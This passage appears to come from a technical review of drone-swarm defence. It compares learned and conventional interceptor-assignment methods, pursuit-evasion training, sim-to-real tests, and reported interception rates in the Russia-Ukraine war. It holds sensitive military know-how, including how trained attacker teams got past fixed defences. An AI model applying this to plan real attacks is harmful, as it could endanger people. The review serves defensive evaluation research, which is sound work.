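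Some of the 22% may come from behaviours that a few more lines of conventional code could produce. Palmas lists "effector load balancing" among the behaviours that emerged from training, but an assignment program can get the same effect from a constraint that no two effectors share a target while other targets remain.

Palmas also claims that the policy adapts to new densities and layouts without retraining, which the experiments do not test. The zones, their values and the effectors stay the same in every episode, and there are always 50 attackers. The policy's input does not include the zones, so the network can only have learned their locations from the rewards. If the defender moved the most valuable zone across the arena, the policy would presumably keep protecting the old location until retrained, whereas the rule would need only new coordinates.

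The policy learned to cope with noisy positions and misreadings of explosive charges, which is a real achievement. But the comparison shows only that it beats one flawed rule in one layout against scripted attackers, which gives little idea of how it would compare with a good planner.

### Three tactics without learning

Allen, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, shows how much difference a better conventional planner can make. The setting is different, since the defenders are interceptor drones and each interception uses up both the defender and the attacker. In each trial, 8 to 12 attackers head for 4 to 8 assets, protected by 10 to 16 defenders, never fewer than the attackers. Defenders fly at 70 to 80 metres per second and attackers at 45 to 55. The attackers either fly directly at their targets or make one to three sudden turns.

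The simplest tactic sends each defender to the nearest attacker. Several defenders can then chase the same one while others fly past.

Coverage-aware assignment corrects this by giving a reward of 1 for the first defender sent to an attacker, 0.1 for the second, 0.01 for the third and so on. It subtracts a travel cost, which is a quarter of the distance divided by the longest distance between any defender and any attacker. Suppose defender 1 is 2 km from attacker A and 6 km from attacker B, while defender 2 is 3 km from A and 8 km from B. The possible plans score as follows:

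| Plan | Reward | Travel cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defenders to A | 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Defender 1 to A, defender 2 to B | 2 | 0.31 | 1.69 |
| Defender 1 to B, defender 2 to A | 2 | 0.28 | 1.72 |

The best plan sends defender 1 to the attacker that is farther from it. With these settings, covering an extra attacker adds at least 0.9 and travel subtracts at most 0.25, so the program never leaves an attacker uncovered while another has two defenders, and distance only affects which defender goes to which attacker. Allen turns each attacker into a row of slots worth 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, which makes the task an ordinary matching problem that standard software solves exactly.

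Differential-game tactics start from the same assignment but plan the flight differently. The program projects the paths of all defenders and attackers a short way ahead, assuming that the attackers fly straight. It then models the engagement as a game in which each defender's objective is to end the planning period close to some attacker and needing little further turning to catch it. The attackers have the opposite objective, and the game penalises both sides for sharp turns. The program approximates the game near the projected paths with linear equations of motion and quadratic objectives, which lets it compute an equilibrium quickly by working backwards step by step from the end. The defenders fly the first part of the resulting plan, and then the program repeats the process from the new positions.

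A defender may switch from one attacker to another during the game. The game's cost has no term that spreads the defenders out, because each defender's cost depends mainly on whichever attacker suits it best. The starting assignment therefore has to spread them out.

Allen ran 1,000 trials of the nearest-target tactic and 500 of each of the others, for each kind of attacker:

| Tactic | Defence success, straight-flying attackers | Defence success, evasive attackers | Evasive attackers intercepted, on average |
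|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest target | 15.7% | 14.6% | 80.2% |
| Coverage-aware assignment | 95.8% | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| Differential game | 96.6% | 96.8% | 99.1% |

Against evasive attackers, spreading the defenders across targets by simple matching raised defence success by 80 points over the nearest-target rule, and the game-theoretic method added another 2.2. If Allen had compared the game-theoretic method only with the nearest-target rule, the whole gain would have seemed to come from game theory. A learned policy's gain over the same rule could likewise come almost entirely from not sending two defenders after one drone.

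### The paired comparison

A gain of 2.2 points could easily be luck, so Allen tested the two better tactics on the same 500 attacks, with identical starting positions, speeds and evasive turns. In each attack, both tactics succeed, both fail, or only one succeeds. Only the attacks where their results differ help show which tactic is better.

The reported averages correspond to 474 successes for coverage-aware assignment and 485 for the game. If the two had faced different random attacks, these totals would imply a probability of about 96% that the game is better. Because both faced identical attacks, Allen puts the probability at 99.9%. The probability would be about that high if 13 attacks were stopped only by the game and 2 only by coverage-aware assignment. Against straight-flying attackers, the totals differ by only 4 and the probability is 85.8%.

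The 99.9% applies only to the direction of the difference, not its size, and only within this simulation. It is also unclear whether the comparison isolates the benefit of game theory, because the coverage-aware defenders steer towards the attacker's current position until the final approach, whereas the game-theoretic defenders plan ahead. Allen did not test defenders that steer for the point where the two paths would meet, which might close part of the gap without any game theory.

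Allen acknowledges the other limits. A central planner sees every aircraft at all times and can always reach every defender. The simulated world is flat. The attackers never see the defenders, and their evasive turns follow a schedule fixed at launch, so they never follow the equilibrium strategy calculated for them in the game.

The rule for counting interceptions is generous too. The simulation moves in steps of about a second, so two aircraft can pass each other between steps without being recorded. To compensate, Allen enlarges the interception range when a defender closes slowly from behind. With typical settings, a defender flying at 75 metres per second is credited with intercepting an attacker flying at 50 from about 76 metres behind, but has to come within 3 metres head-on. A success rate near 97% depends partly on this rule. Allen leaves out attackers faster than the defenders because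 the rule would be unrealistic for them.

### Average interception and defence success

The nearest-target tactic stopped 80.2% of evasive attackers but stopped every attacker in only 14.6% of attacks. If each of ten attackers independently had an 80.2% chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping all ten would be 0.802^10, or about 11%. The observed figure is slightly higher, in small part because the number of attackers varied. Misses also probably cluster in the same attacks, which leaves more attacks with none.

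The gap between the average interception rate and the share of successful defences widens as swarms grow. To have a 95% chance of stopping all of ten independent attackers, a defence has to intercept each one with a probability of 99.5%, and for fifty attackers this rises to 99.9%. When interception rates are this high, the average obscures both failures and improvements. The average was 99.0% with coverage-aware assignment and 99.1% with the game, but the share of failed defences fell from 5.4% to 3.2%.

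The right measure depends on what the defender is protecting. Defence success suits a site such as a fuel store, where a single hit would be a disaster. Palmas's measure makes more sense for several sites that can each absorb some damage, because it weights every hit by the value of the zone and the size of the charge, whereas defence success counts one hit on a car park and ten on a power station as the same failure. However, an average of 40.70% damage does not show whether the learned policy ever stops an entire attack, or how much damage the worst attacks do. Palmas plots the spread of outcomes but bases the main comparison on averages.

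### Guarantees for online allocation

Some planners come with mathematical guarantees, which neither Palmas nor Allen offers. These guarantees are useful, but they sometimes cover something other than the safety of the site.

Pandey and Muniraj (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, study six defenders against ten slower attackers when sensors may miss some attackers. At regular intervals, their method gives each detected attacker a threat score that combines how soon it could reach the site, how close it is, how central it is to the attackers' communication network, and a predicted probability of a breach. The method then matches defenders to attackers and limits how often a defender may change target, since each change wastes flying time.

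Their main result bounds the expected time until no attackers are left. With A attackers and D defenders, where A is at least D, the bound is

detection time + (A − D) / (Θ·D) + (1 + ln D) / Θ

Time is counted in decision windows. Θ is the smallest share of possible engagements that the defence can expect to complete in each window. It equals the share of defenders that carry out an engagement multiplied by the chance that an engagement succeeds. While attackers outnumber defenders, every defender has a target and the number of attackers falls at a steady rate, which gives the middle term. Once there are fewer attackers than defenders, their number shrinks by a fixed proportion per window, which gives the logarithm.

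This bound does not account for how soon the attackers arrive, so a defence can satisfy it and still lose the site. The proof also assumes that Θ never falls below a fixed positive number after the first detection, which is a strong assumption when sensors lose track of their targets.

Pandey and Muniraj report that their method intercepted 99.9% of attackers on average with perfect sensing and 85.6% with imperfect sensing, over 5,000 runs each. In a separate set of 100 runs with imperfect sensing and slightly different settings, the method kept every attacker from the site in only 23% of runs. This is about the 21% expected if each of ten attackers were intercepted independently with probability 0.856.

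They then changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Runs without a breach | Average time to first capture (steps) | Estimated Θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 23% | 17.9 | 0.155 |
| No breach prediction | 23% | 18.1 | 0.160 |
| No network centrality | 26% | 17.9 | 0.164 |
| Time as the only criterion | 26% | 19.5 | 0.147 |
| Greedy matching | 7% | 18.1 | 0.190 |

The elaborate threat score made no measurable difference, as 100 runs are too few to distinguish 23% from 26%. Replacing the optimal matching with a greedy one let attackers through far more often, yet greedy matching made its first capture just as early and had the highest estimated Θ. With these estimates, the formula gives about 22 windows for the full method and 18 for greedy matching, a better bound for the version with more breaches. The bound concerns the speed of captures, so it does not replace counting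 breaches.

### Committing to a defence that the attacker can study

The other kind of guarantee concerns attackers who have studied the defence. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a strategy, and the attacker learns it and picks the best reply. The defender can keep an advantage by committing to probabilities of taking each action instead of a fixed plan.

Suppose one defender must protect the power station, worth 10, and the fuel depot, worth 2, against one attacker, and a guarded site is safe. If the defender always guards the station, the attacker hits the depot for a loss of 2. If the defender chooses a site by coin toss, the attacker hits the station for an expected loss of 5. If the defender guards the station with probability 5/6 and the depot otherwise, the expected loss is 1.67 whichever site the attacker chooses, even if the attacker knows these odds.

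*Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) extends this to whole cities, modelled as networks of up to 277,000 places. Each attacking drone can strike several targets before its battery or payload runs out. The attackers know the probability that the defender will station a drone in a given place, but not where the drones actually are. The defender can track an attacking drone only after its first strike. The algorithm divides the city into neighbourhoods, solves a game between one attacker and one defender in each, and then works out how often to station a defender in each neighbourhood.

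Under certain conditions, the result is close to the best possible commitment, and keeping every drone within one neighbourhood loses at most 2·A·P·δ. Here A is the number of attacking drones, P the number of strikes each can make, and δ the value below which the algorithm ignores a target. Errors in the neighbourhood games add to this loss. With four attackers, four strikes each and δ = 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, this bound is 32, while the attackers could destroy targets worth at most 80. The guarantee is tight only if the ignored targets are worth very little.

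The conditions require the neighbourhoods to lie so far apart that a drone in one cannot reach a valuable target in another, and there must be more than four neighbourhoods for every drone on the larger side. One defender's presence must also nearly eliminate what a single attacker can gain. With the 32 neighbourhoods used in most of the experiments, it would have to cut that gain by more than 99.8%. Mutzari and colleagues accept that the definition is restrictive, and their small worked example fails two of the conditions. They present the experiments as evidence that the method works anyway.

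In 80 real cities with randomly assigned target values, the defender's expected loss was lower than under a greedy defence by an average factor of 2.84. In six cities where seven security officials had rated the types of target, the average advantage was 34%. The greedy defence did better in one of the six until the researchers used a finer approximation of the neighbourhood games. Solving the largest city took three and a half hours on one processor, so a defender would have to plan in advance.

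The greedy defence is also a modest baseline. It chooses neighbourhoods by value, but each drone then starts at a random point within its neighbourhood. A fixed rule that placed each drone near the most valuable targets would have been a stronger baseline and simple to write.

### Running both kinds of planner in one simulator

These four studies cannot be ranked because they measure different things under different conditions. Palmas measures damage from drones that fly at fixed ground effectors, Allen counts perfect defences by faster interceptors, Pandey and Muniraj work with unreliable detection, and Mutzari and colleagues calculate expected losses in a city. Researchers would have to test a learned planner and a conventional one against the same attacks to tell which is better. Wu and colleagues compared their two-layer learner with other methods in this way, but did not include an ordinary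 assignment algorithm.

Palmas's released code would be an easy place to start, since it includes the simulator and the trained policy. A conventional planner for it could estimate the damage that each effector would prevent by shooting at each drone, reduce this estimate according to the time needed to turn, and match effectors to drones at every step. With four effectors and 50 drones, the matching problem is small enough that computing time would not be an obstacle. The planner should receive the same noisy positions as the network and use several past positions to estimate where each drone is going.

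The learned policy might still outperform step-by-step matching, which is short-sighted, as the earlier example of the power station and the depot showed. A network trained on the damage done over a whole attack can learn to hold an effector ready for a later wave. It may also have learned how far to trust a doubtful reading of a drone's explosive charge. Testing whether the policy's foresight justifies the training would require comparing it with a planner that looks several steps ahead, like the one by Pytlak and colleagues. If the learned policy beat the short-sighted planner but only equalled this one, its remaining advantage would be speed.

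Shared simulators would make it routine to compare learned and conventional planners. *ARES*, by Honhaga, Do and colleagues, presents a simulator for training reinforcement learning agents to counter drones, developed at the University of Adelaide with Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Users can add their own agents, adversaries, countermeasures and rewards, so a conventional planner could in principle replace a learned one.

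Allen's pairing would let such a test separate the methods in fewer runs, because every method would face identical attacks. The test should report average damage together with defence success, and it should vary the zones, the effectors and the number of attackers, which Palmas held fixed. This would show whether a network's advantage came from learning something general about choosing targets or from memorising one arena.

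## Attackers that learn, and tests on real drones

Most of the defences described so far faced scripted attackers, which do not adapt to the defence. A real attacker can watch a defence and look for its weak points. To prepare for this, some researchers also give the attackers a policy and train both sides against each other in the same simulator, which is called co-training. Many papers call it self-play, although strictly that term means a program playing against copies of itself, as chess programs do.

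Much of this work replaces swarm defence with a simpler game in which a pursuer tries to catch an evader. The results only partly apply to attackers, because an attacker has to reach a particular place, which limits where it can go, whereas an evader only has to avoid capture.

### Cycling and forgetting

Suppose an attacker can strike either of two equally valuable sites, one on the left and one on the right, and a single defender can guard only one. If the attacker always goes left, the defender learns to guard the left. The attacker then learns to go right, the defender follows, and the cycle repeats. Each side keeps beating the opponent it last trained against, but neither improves overall. The usual remedy, fictitious self-play, is to keep copies of all past opponents and train against the whole pool. The pool would soon hold about as many attackers that go left as go right, and each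 side's average behaviour would approach choosing left or right at random with equal probability, which is the best either can do.

Training a neural network against a new opponent also overwrites weights it needed against old ones, so the policy over-fits to its current opponent and forgets the others. This does not show up in training curves that include only results against the current opponent.

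In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one quadcopter to keep another within its forward field of view, and the other to break away. Over one training run, the share of time the pursuer kept its training partner in view rose from 16% to 91%. Against an evader saved after 10,000 training updates, however, its rate fell from 73% at that point to 54% at the end. In a second run, the pursuer finished at 79% against its partner, while its rate against the saved evader fell from 71% to 43%.

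Hansen, Louette and colleagues found forgetting in a game closer to defence in *Autonomous Drone Combat*. One simulated drone heads for a fixed target and another tries to collide with it first. Defenders that trained only against the current attacker did slightly better against attackers from their own stage of training than against much earlier or later ones. When the defender instead met a randomly chosen past attacker about a fifth of the time, its final rating on the Elo scale, which chess players use, was about 1450, up from about 1350. Between two players on one scale, a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%. However, the researchers seem to have rated each set of defenders against its own attackers, so the gain is less certain than that figure suggests.

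### One interceptor against one evader

In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, researchers from Thales and French public laboratories trained a quadcopter carrying a net to catch another quadcopter of equal agility. Both drones' networks learned with PPO and set total thrust and rotation rates directly, which allows very sharp manoeuvres. The pursuer earned 10 points for a catch and lost 30 for crashing or leaving the arena. Neither drone earned anything when its opponent crashed, so that neither would learn to force crashes.

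The two sides went through cycles. The pursuer first became good at catching an evader that could barely fly, lost that ability when the evader learned to dodge, and then found a new way to catch it. This happened several times before the results settled. The researchers then ran 10,000 simulated fights of up to ten seconds for each pairing. In an arena 40 metres wide, the pursuers caught the evader in these shares of fights:

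| Pursuer | Hovering evader | Scripted evader that flies away | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies straight at the evader | 100% | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Proportional navigation | 97.5% | 68.8% | 49.2% |
| Learned | 20.7% | 34.0% | 66.5% |

Proportional navigation is a missile guidance rule that turns the pursuer in proportion to how fast its line of sight to the target is rotating. The learned pursuer was the best of the three pursuers against the evader it had trained with, but much worse than proportional navigation against the other two evaders. It usually ran out of time against a hovering target. The researchers attribute this to training, where the evader always tried to escape, so the pursuer never learned what to do with one that stayed put. In a smaller arena, 8 metres wide, the learned pursuer caught the learned evader 78.8% of the time and the hovering one 90.7% of the time,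 perhaps because walls force an evader to slow down more often.

The walls also make the simple rules look worse than they are, because neither rule accounts for the arena's edges. The pursuer that flew straight at the learned evader crashed or left the arena in 73.5% of fights, but over an open field it would have had only the ground to avoid.

### Three interceptors with nets

The follow-up, *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, sets three pursuers against one evader. It trains against the latest opponent in only half of the fights, rather than all of them. The other half use prioritised fictitious self-play, which draws opponents from a pool and favours those that are hard to beat.

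The pursuers' score ρ against an evader is 1 − t/τ if they catch it at time t in a fight of maximum length τ. It is 0 if they crash or fail to catch it, and 1 if the evader crashes. The program picks each evader from the pool with probability proportional to (1 − ρ)², so the pursuers rarely practise against evaders they already catch quickly. If the pool holds three evaders and the pursuers score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 against them, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, and the program picks those evaders about 1%, 28% and 71% of the time.

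The researchers trained pursuers in several ways and tested each team against several evaders, again in 10,000 simulated fights per pairing. The table gives the catch rates:

| Pursuers | Scripted evader | Evader trained against latest opponent | Evader trained against a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance rule with collision avoidance | 71.9% | 64.7% | 20.0% |
| Trained against a scripted evader | 65.2% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
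| Trained against latest opponent | 69.3% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Trained against a pool | 88.1% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

Pursuers trained against a scripted evader caught it about two times in three. They caught the strongest learned evader about one time in thirty, and a pursuer crashed in 84% of those fights. These pursuers did worse than the guidance rule in every column, so training against a script gave no advantage over the rule here.

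The 88.4% in the last column slightly overstates the pool-trained team's advantage, because that evader was trained in the same run and the other teams had never faced it. But the pool-trained pursuers also did best against the evaders from other runs, which were new to them. The researchers did not test a hovering evader, the case in which their single interceptor had failed. They ran all of these tests in simulation and have not yet flown the pursuers on real drones.

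### How much a pool helps

In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing opponents from a pool when training one pursuer against one evader. They trained 13 generations of each, freezing every generation before training the next. One version trained only against the latest opponent. Another drew evenly from the pool, which also held some simple scripted opponents. A third drew 70% of its opponents evenly from the pool and chose difficult ones for the other 30%.

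They then tested each version's final pursuer and evader against the other versions' learned opponents and took the lower of the two win rates as the score, so a method could not score well with one strong side and one weak one. Over three training runs, the average scores were 0.27 for the latest-opponent version, 0.40 for the even-draw version and 0.59 for the mixture version.

The mixture had a weakness that resembles the French result. The program counted hovering, circling and figure-of-eight evaders as a single opponent, so as the pursuer succeeded against the moving ones, it practised less against the hovering one and got worse at catching it. Giving the hovering evader its own entry fixed the problem.

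Tang and colleagues got the opposite ranking. When each side had the same amount of practice, training against the latest opponent gave the best average results for both the pursuer and the evader, ahead of both kinds of pool. Their pursuer had to keep its target in view rather than catch it. They compared only two training runs per method, so I would not conclude much from the ranking, but the benefit of a pool depends on the task and the length of training.

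A harder test is to freeze a trained policy and train a new opponent only against it. In *UC-PSRO*, Jiang (2026) ran this test in simulation with a swarm of 25 drones and a small training budget, and found that self-play did not reliably produce more robust policies than training against a scripted opponent.

### Attackers trained against a fixed defence

Llanes, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning cooperative strategies for drone swarms using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a paper from Georgia Tech and Sandia National Laboratories for the robotics conference ICRA, applied the same kind of pressure to defences that do not learn. The defenders guard a point and follow one of two fixed rules, either flying straight at an assigned attacker or using proportional navigation with a correction for the attacker's acceleration. They can accelerate harder than the attackers, so a lone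 attacker has little chance. The attackers learn as a team. The table gives the share of attackers that reached the point in simulation:

| Attackers | 2 v 2, straight pursuit | 2 v 2, navigation rule | 4 v 4, straight pursuit | 4 v 4, navigation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with no defenders present | 14% | 11% | 6% | 8% |
| Trained one against one | 23% | 9.5% | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| Trained as a team against these defenders | 96.5% | 94% | 86% | 54% |

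These defences let through between half and nearly all of the attackers that had practised against them, so testing only against the attackers in the first row would have overstated how well they work. The attackers got through partly because each defender tracks only its own target and ignores the other defenders, which a team of attackers can learn to exploit.

Llanes and colleagues gave the attackers some advantages that a real team would lack. The attackers know every aircraft's exact position and which defender is chasing which attacker, and they practised against a perfect copy of the defence. The defenders start with randomly assigned targets and never adapt. A defence that coordinated its drones, or that trained against these attackers in turn, would presumably have done better. Even so, the result weakens any success rate measured only against scripted attackers, including Allen's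 for game-theoretic tactics and Wang, Sun and colleagues' for herding. Those figures measure how well a defence handles particular scripts. (Training attackers in this way also produces capable attackers, which is a risk in itself.)

A convincing test needs both scripted and adaptive opponents, because a pursuer that beats a clever evader may still fail against a hovering drone. It also needs an attacker trained against the finished defence.

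### Why simulated skill can fail in flight

A policy learns the physics of its simulator, including the mistakes, and delay is one source of error. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues set the lag between the network's command and the drone's response at 20 milliseconds in their simulator. Their fastest pursuer reached 4.87 metres per second in flight. At that speed a drone travels about 10 centimetres during the lag, which is the full distance at which the simulator counted a capture.

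Tang and colleagues also leave out drag, the flexing of the propeller blades and the extra lift near the floor. These omissions matter less in a small room than they would for a fast interceptor outdoors, because drag grows quickly with speed.

Sensing is probably the largest gap, and the indoor tests mostly avoid the problem by using motion capture. Cameras around the room track markers on every drone and report their positions 100 or 200 times a second. An interceptor outdoors has to find the target itself and estimate its speed. When Sánchez Roncero and colleagues hid the evader's velocity from their pursuer in simulation, the pursuer took longer to close in and made fewer captures.

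The common remedy is domain randomisation. The simulator draws new physical values for each training fight, so the policy has to work across a range that, with luck, includes the real drone's values. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues varied the drone's mass by ±10%, its thrust and motor response by ±20%, and its drag between half and twice the nominal value. They started from rough figures for a similar drone and relied on the randomisation to cover the errors.

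Tang and colleagues relied more on measurement. They flew each drone by hand through about 50 trajectories, compared the commands with the responses, and set delays of 45 milliseconds for thrust and 30 for rotation. They then randomised only a few quantities around those values, because earlier work on small quadcopters had found that accurate measurement is essential and that indiscriminate randomisation can make a policy worse. A policy trained to cope with a very wide range of drones may fly the real one too cautiously. Both groups also penalised abrupt changes in commands, which real motors follow poorly.

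The French group used no randomisation and relied on a detailed model of its drone. Over each hundredth of a second, its simulator's predicted position was off by about 9 millimetres horizontally. If those errors all pointed the same way, they would add up to almost a metre in one second, but the policy receives the true position at every step and can correct. The researchers still list sensitivity to such mismatches as a limitation and suggest randomisation as the next step. All three approaches produced policies that flew without retraining, but the drones and tasks differed, so the flights do not show which approach is best.

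### What happened in flight

The French group flew one real quadcopter against a simulated evader. The pursuer made seven catches in 28 seconds, or one every 4 seconds, without crashing. In simulation, the average time to catch this evader in a room of that size was 3.8 seconds. The agreement is encouraging, but a single half-minute flight is too little data to detect a moderate drop in performance.

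Sánchez Roncero and colleagues tested both pursuer and evader on real drones, flying two 40-gram Crazyflies in 42 flights. Learned policies controlled both drones in 19 of them. The best pursuer made 27 captures in 31 flights, including 10 in 13 flights against learned evaders. The best evader escaped eight times in the other 11 flights.

These results look better than those in simulation, where the same pursuer caught learned evaders 43% of the time from starting points all over the arena, but the flights were easier. The researchers widened the capture distance from 10 to 15 centimetres because the drones' propeller guards can touch before their centres come within 10. They also raised the time limit from 10 seconds to 12 and started the drones from set hovering positions. At least two of the ten captures of learned evaders came after the tenth second and would have counted as escapes in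 simulation. Without simulated fights under the flight rules, the drop in performance from simulation to hardware is unknown.

In ten flights by Tang and colleagues, with each policy running on its own drone, the pursuer kept the evader in view 64.1% of the time, against 63.8% in simulation. Although the averages were close, the rate varied from flight to flight with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, and the evader's speed in flight differed from its simulated speed by about 0.7 metres per second.

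*Bidirectional Task-Motion Planning Based on Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Confrontation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Beihang group that built the two-layer learner for target assignment. Here the upper network chooses whether each robot chases, supports a teammate, searches or escapes. Its reward includes the lower network's, so it learns to avoid orders that the lower network cannot carry out. Against equal numbers of scripted opponents, with five to nine robots a side, the method won 81% to 85% of simulated fights, compared with 52% to 59% without the shared reward.

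The researchers then simulated some of the faults that occur in real equipment. The win rate stayed above 73% as long as fewer than 10% of messages were lost and sensor noise was within 5%. In a motion-capture room, three real robots beat three others, but the researchers don't report the number of trials or the win rate. The simulated drop from above 80% to 73% is therefore the only estimate of how much the win rate might fall on real hardware, and it covers only the faults they simulated.

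Llanes and colleagues flew two learned attackers against two rule-following defenders, all Crazyflies. Motor limits kept the drones below 1 metre per second, so they retrained the attackers with lower limits and loosened several of the distances that decide a fight, one from 0.2 to 0.5 metres. The attackers reached their goal in the flight the paper describes. The main obstacle was the radio link, which delayed commands and carried too little data. The test ran best with a separate radio for each team.

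### How many drones have flown

Two other groups have flown small learned contests. *MADR* (2025) describes two Crazyflies in three-minute chases, in which the better of two learned pursuit policies held the evader within capture range for 26.4% of the time and the other for 11.6%. *HOLA-Drone* (2024) covers pursuers that have to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, first in simulation with three pursuers and two evaders and then on Crazyflies. The table sets the largest simulated contest in each study beside the number of machines that flew or drove under learned control:

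| Study | Largest simulated contest | Under learned control in a real contest |
|---|---|---|
| *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* | 1 v 1 | 1, against a simulated evader |
| *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | 3 v 1 | None |
| Hansen and colleagues | 1 v 1 | None |
| Sánchez Roncero and colleagues | 1 v 1 | 2 |
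| Tang and colleagues | 1 v 1 | 2 |
| *MADR* | 1 v 1 | 2 |
| Llanes and colleagues | 4 v 4 | 2 |
| *HOLA-Drone* | 3 v 2 | At most 3 pursuers |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 v 20 | 3 robots |
| Wang, Yu and colleagues | 50 v 50 | 2 |

In these indoor contests, learned policies controlled at most three machines on a side, while Jeloka and colleagues simulated 100 a side. Cui and colleagues flew ten quadcopters with a learned policy, but without an opponent. Outdoors, van Hamersveld and colleagues' interceptor is a single aircraft. *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a team of pursuers that flew among obstacles using their own laser scanners but received the evader's position instead of detecting it.

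Small indoor tests can show that a network runs fast enough on real equipment and that its flying skills carry over from the simulator, but they are weak evidence of a success rate. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues flew each pairing at most five times, and a pursuer that succeeds only 55% of the time would make five captures in a row about one time in twenty.

The indoor contests are even weaker evidence about swarms, because a swarm's difficulties grow with its size. Four drones form 6 pairs that could collide, and a hundred form 4,950. The number of ways to match defenders to attackers grows even faster. Even four Crazyflies worked best with two radios, and Llanes and colleagues had to stagger their hovering positions to keep drones out of each other's downwash. None of the indoor contests comes near saturation.

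As a cheap intermediate step, a laboratory could build on the French set-up by flying a few real drones inside a simulated swarm. Their policies would face dozens of opponents, while their motors and delays would be real. Collisions, downwash and radio traffic among the simulated drones would still depend on the simulator, and testing those effects requires flying large numbers of real drones.

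## Military tasks, programmes and use in war

Armed forces already launch far more drones than any laboratory can fly, and several military programmes aim at the same tasks as the research. Public accounts seldom explain what controls the drones, so it takes care to distinguish a learned policy from a script, a human pilot or a camera that recognises targets.

### The tasks and the decisions that drones share

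Base defence is the military task closest to the simulations. The base is fixed, the defender knows which parts of it matter most, and the attackers must come to it, as in the dome game that Wang, Yu and colleagues studied. The defending drones have to divide the approaches among themselves and decide how many to send against the first group when a second may follow. According to Defense News' *US Air Force seeks rapidly deployable drone swarms for base security* (2026), the US Air Force wants cargo aircraft to carry such a swarm to its bases, where the drones would guard the parked aircraft.

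Screening an area is mostly a matter of coverage. Drones spread out along a line and report or block whatever crosses it, much as Uzun and Üre's defenders do on their boundary ring. They must coordinate both their spacing and their recharging shifts, though the simulations mostly ignore the shifts. If each drone watches 500 metres of a 20 km perimeter, 40 must be in the air at once. Small swarm drones fly for only about 30 minutes (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*). If recharging takes an hour, the defender needs 120 drones and must replace the 40 in the air every half hour without leaving a gap. Training a policy on short fights with full batteries does not prepare it for these changeovers.

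When defenders protect a moving convoy or ship, the time they have to stop an attacker depends on the direction it comes from. If a convoy drives at 20 metres per second and a drone flies at 50, a drone starting 10 km ahead arrives in 143 seconds, while one starting 10 km behind takes 333. The defenders have to decide together how far to shift the formation forward and which of them can break off, since one that turns back to meet an attacker may not catch up again. The Air Force request includes a version of this task, because the drones are also meant to protect the transport aircraft that carry them. The most thoroughly tested learned defences, such as Wang, Sun and colleagues' herding policy, guard a fixed area.

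All these tasks involve allocating interceptors. The drones jointly decide which defender takes which attacker, whether to switch targets and how many interceptors to hold in reserve. No drone can make these decisions from its own view alone, because the right choice depends on what the others are doing.

In a saturation attack, the defence has to choose which drones to let through, a choice that smaller attacks do not force. It also has to split its effort between layers, because every interceptor held back near the target is one fewer for the outer layers. Associated Press' *Russia says its defenses intercepted over 1,300 Ukrainian drones* (2026) quotes Moscow's mayor as saying that about 600 drones flew towards the Moscow region one night in November. Defences shot down most of them far from the capital and 191 on the approach to it. On those figures, the outer layers dealt with roughly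 two thirds of the attack.

### Attack and interception figures

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defeating the Drones* reports that Russia attacked Ukraine with 741 small drones in a single day in July 2025. Sixteen months later, the largest reported figures were for Ukrainian attacks on Russia. Russia's defence ministry said that it had shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones by the morning of 16 November 2026, its highest claim of the war, and CBS News' *At least 10 reported killed across Ukraine* (2026) reports a Russian claim of 1,246 for a night later that month. ABC News notes that nobody could verify the 1,336 figure and that Russian officials did not disclose how many drones reached their targets, so these claims cannot be used to calculate an interception rate.

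Ukrainian figures do. Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gives 6,473 Shahed-type drones launched in that month and 4,859 destroyed, or 75%. The rate depends heavily on the engine:

| Period | Drones counted | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Overall rate | 80.2% |
| March 2026 | Overall rate | 90% |
| 30 September 2026 | Jet-powered Shaheds, best day reported | 84% |
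| October 2026 | Jet-powered Shaheds | 66% |
| October 2026 | Conventional Shaheds | 89% |
| October 2026 | Both kinds | 75% |

The first two rows come from Kossov's *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026), and the third from The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). The overall rates may include drones that the October count leaves out, so the fall from 90% to 75% is only a rough comparison.

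Most of that fall probably reflects the mix of drones. The two October rates and the total imply that about 4,000 of the drones launched, or 60%, had jet engines. If only one drone in ten had been a jet, Ukraine would have stopped 87% of them at the same two rates. Jets also made up roughly five in six of the 1,614 Shahed-type drones that the defence did not destroy.

Ukraine expanded its fleet of interceptor drones in spring 2026. They flew nearly 55% more sorties in March than in February and had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. Within months, Russia was using many more jet-powered drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), which tracks weekly launches and interceptions, counts about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July. The gap between launches and interceptions began to widen again in June.

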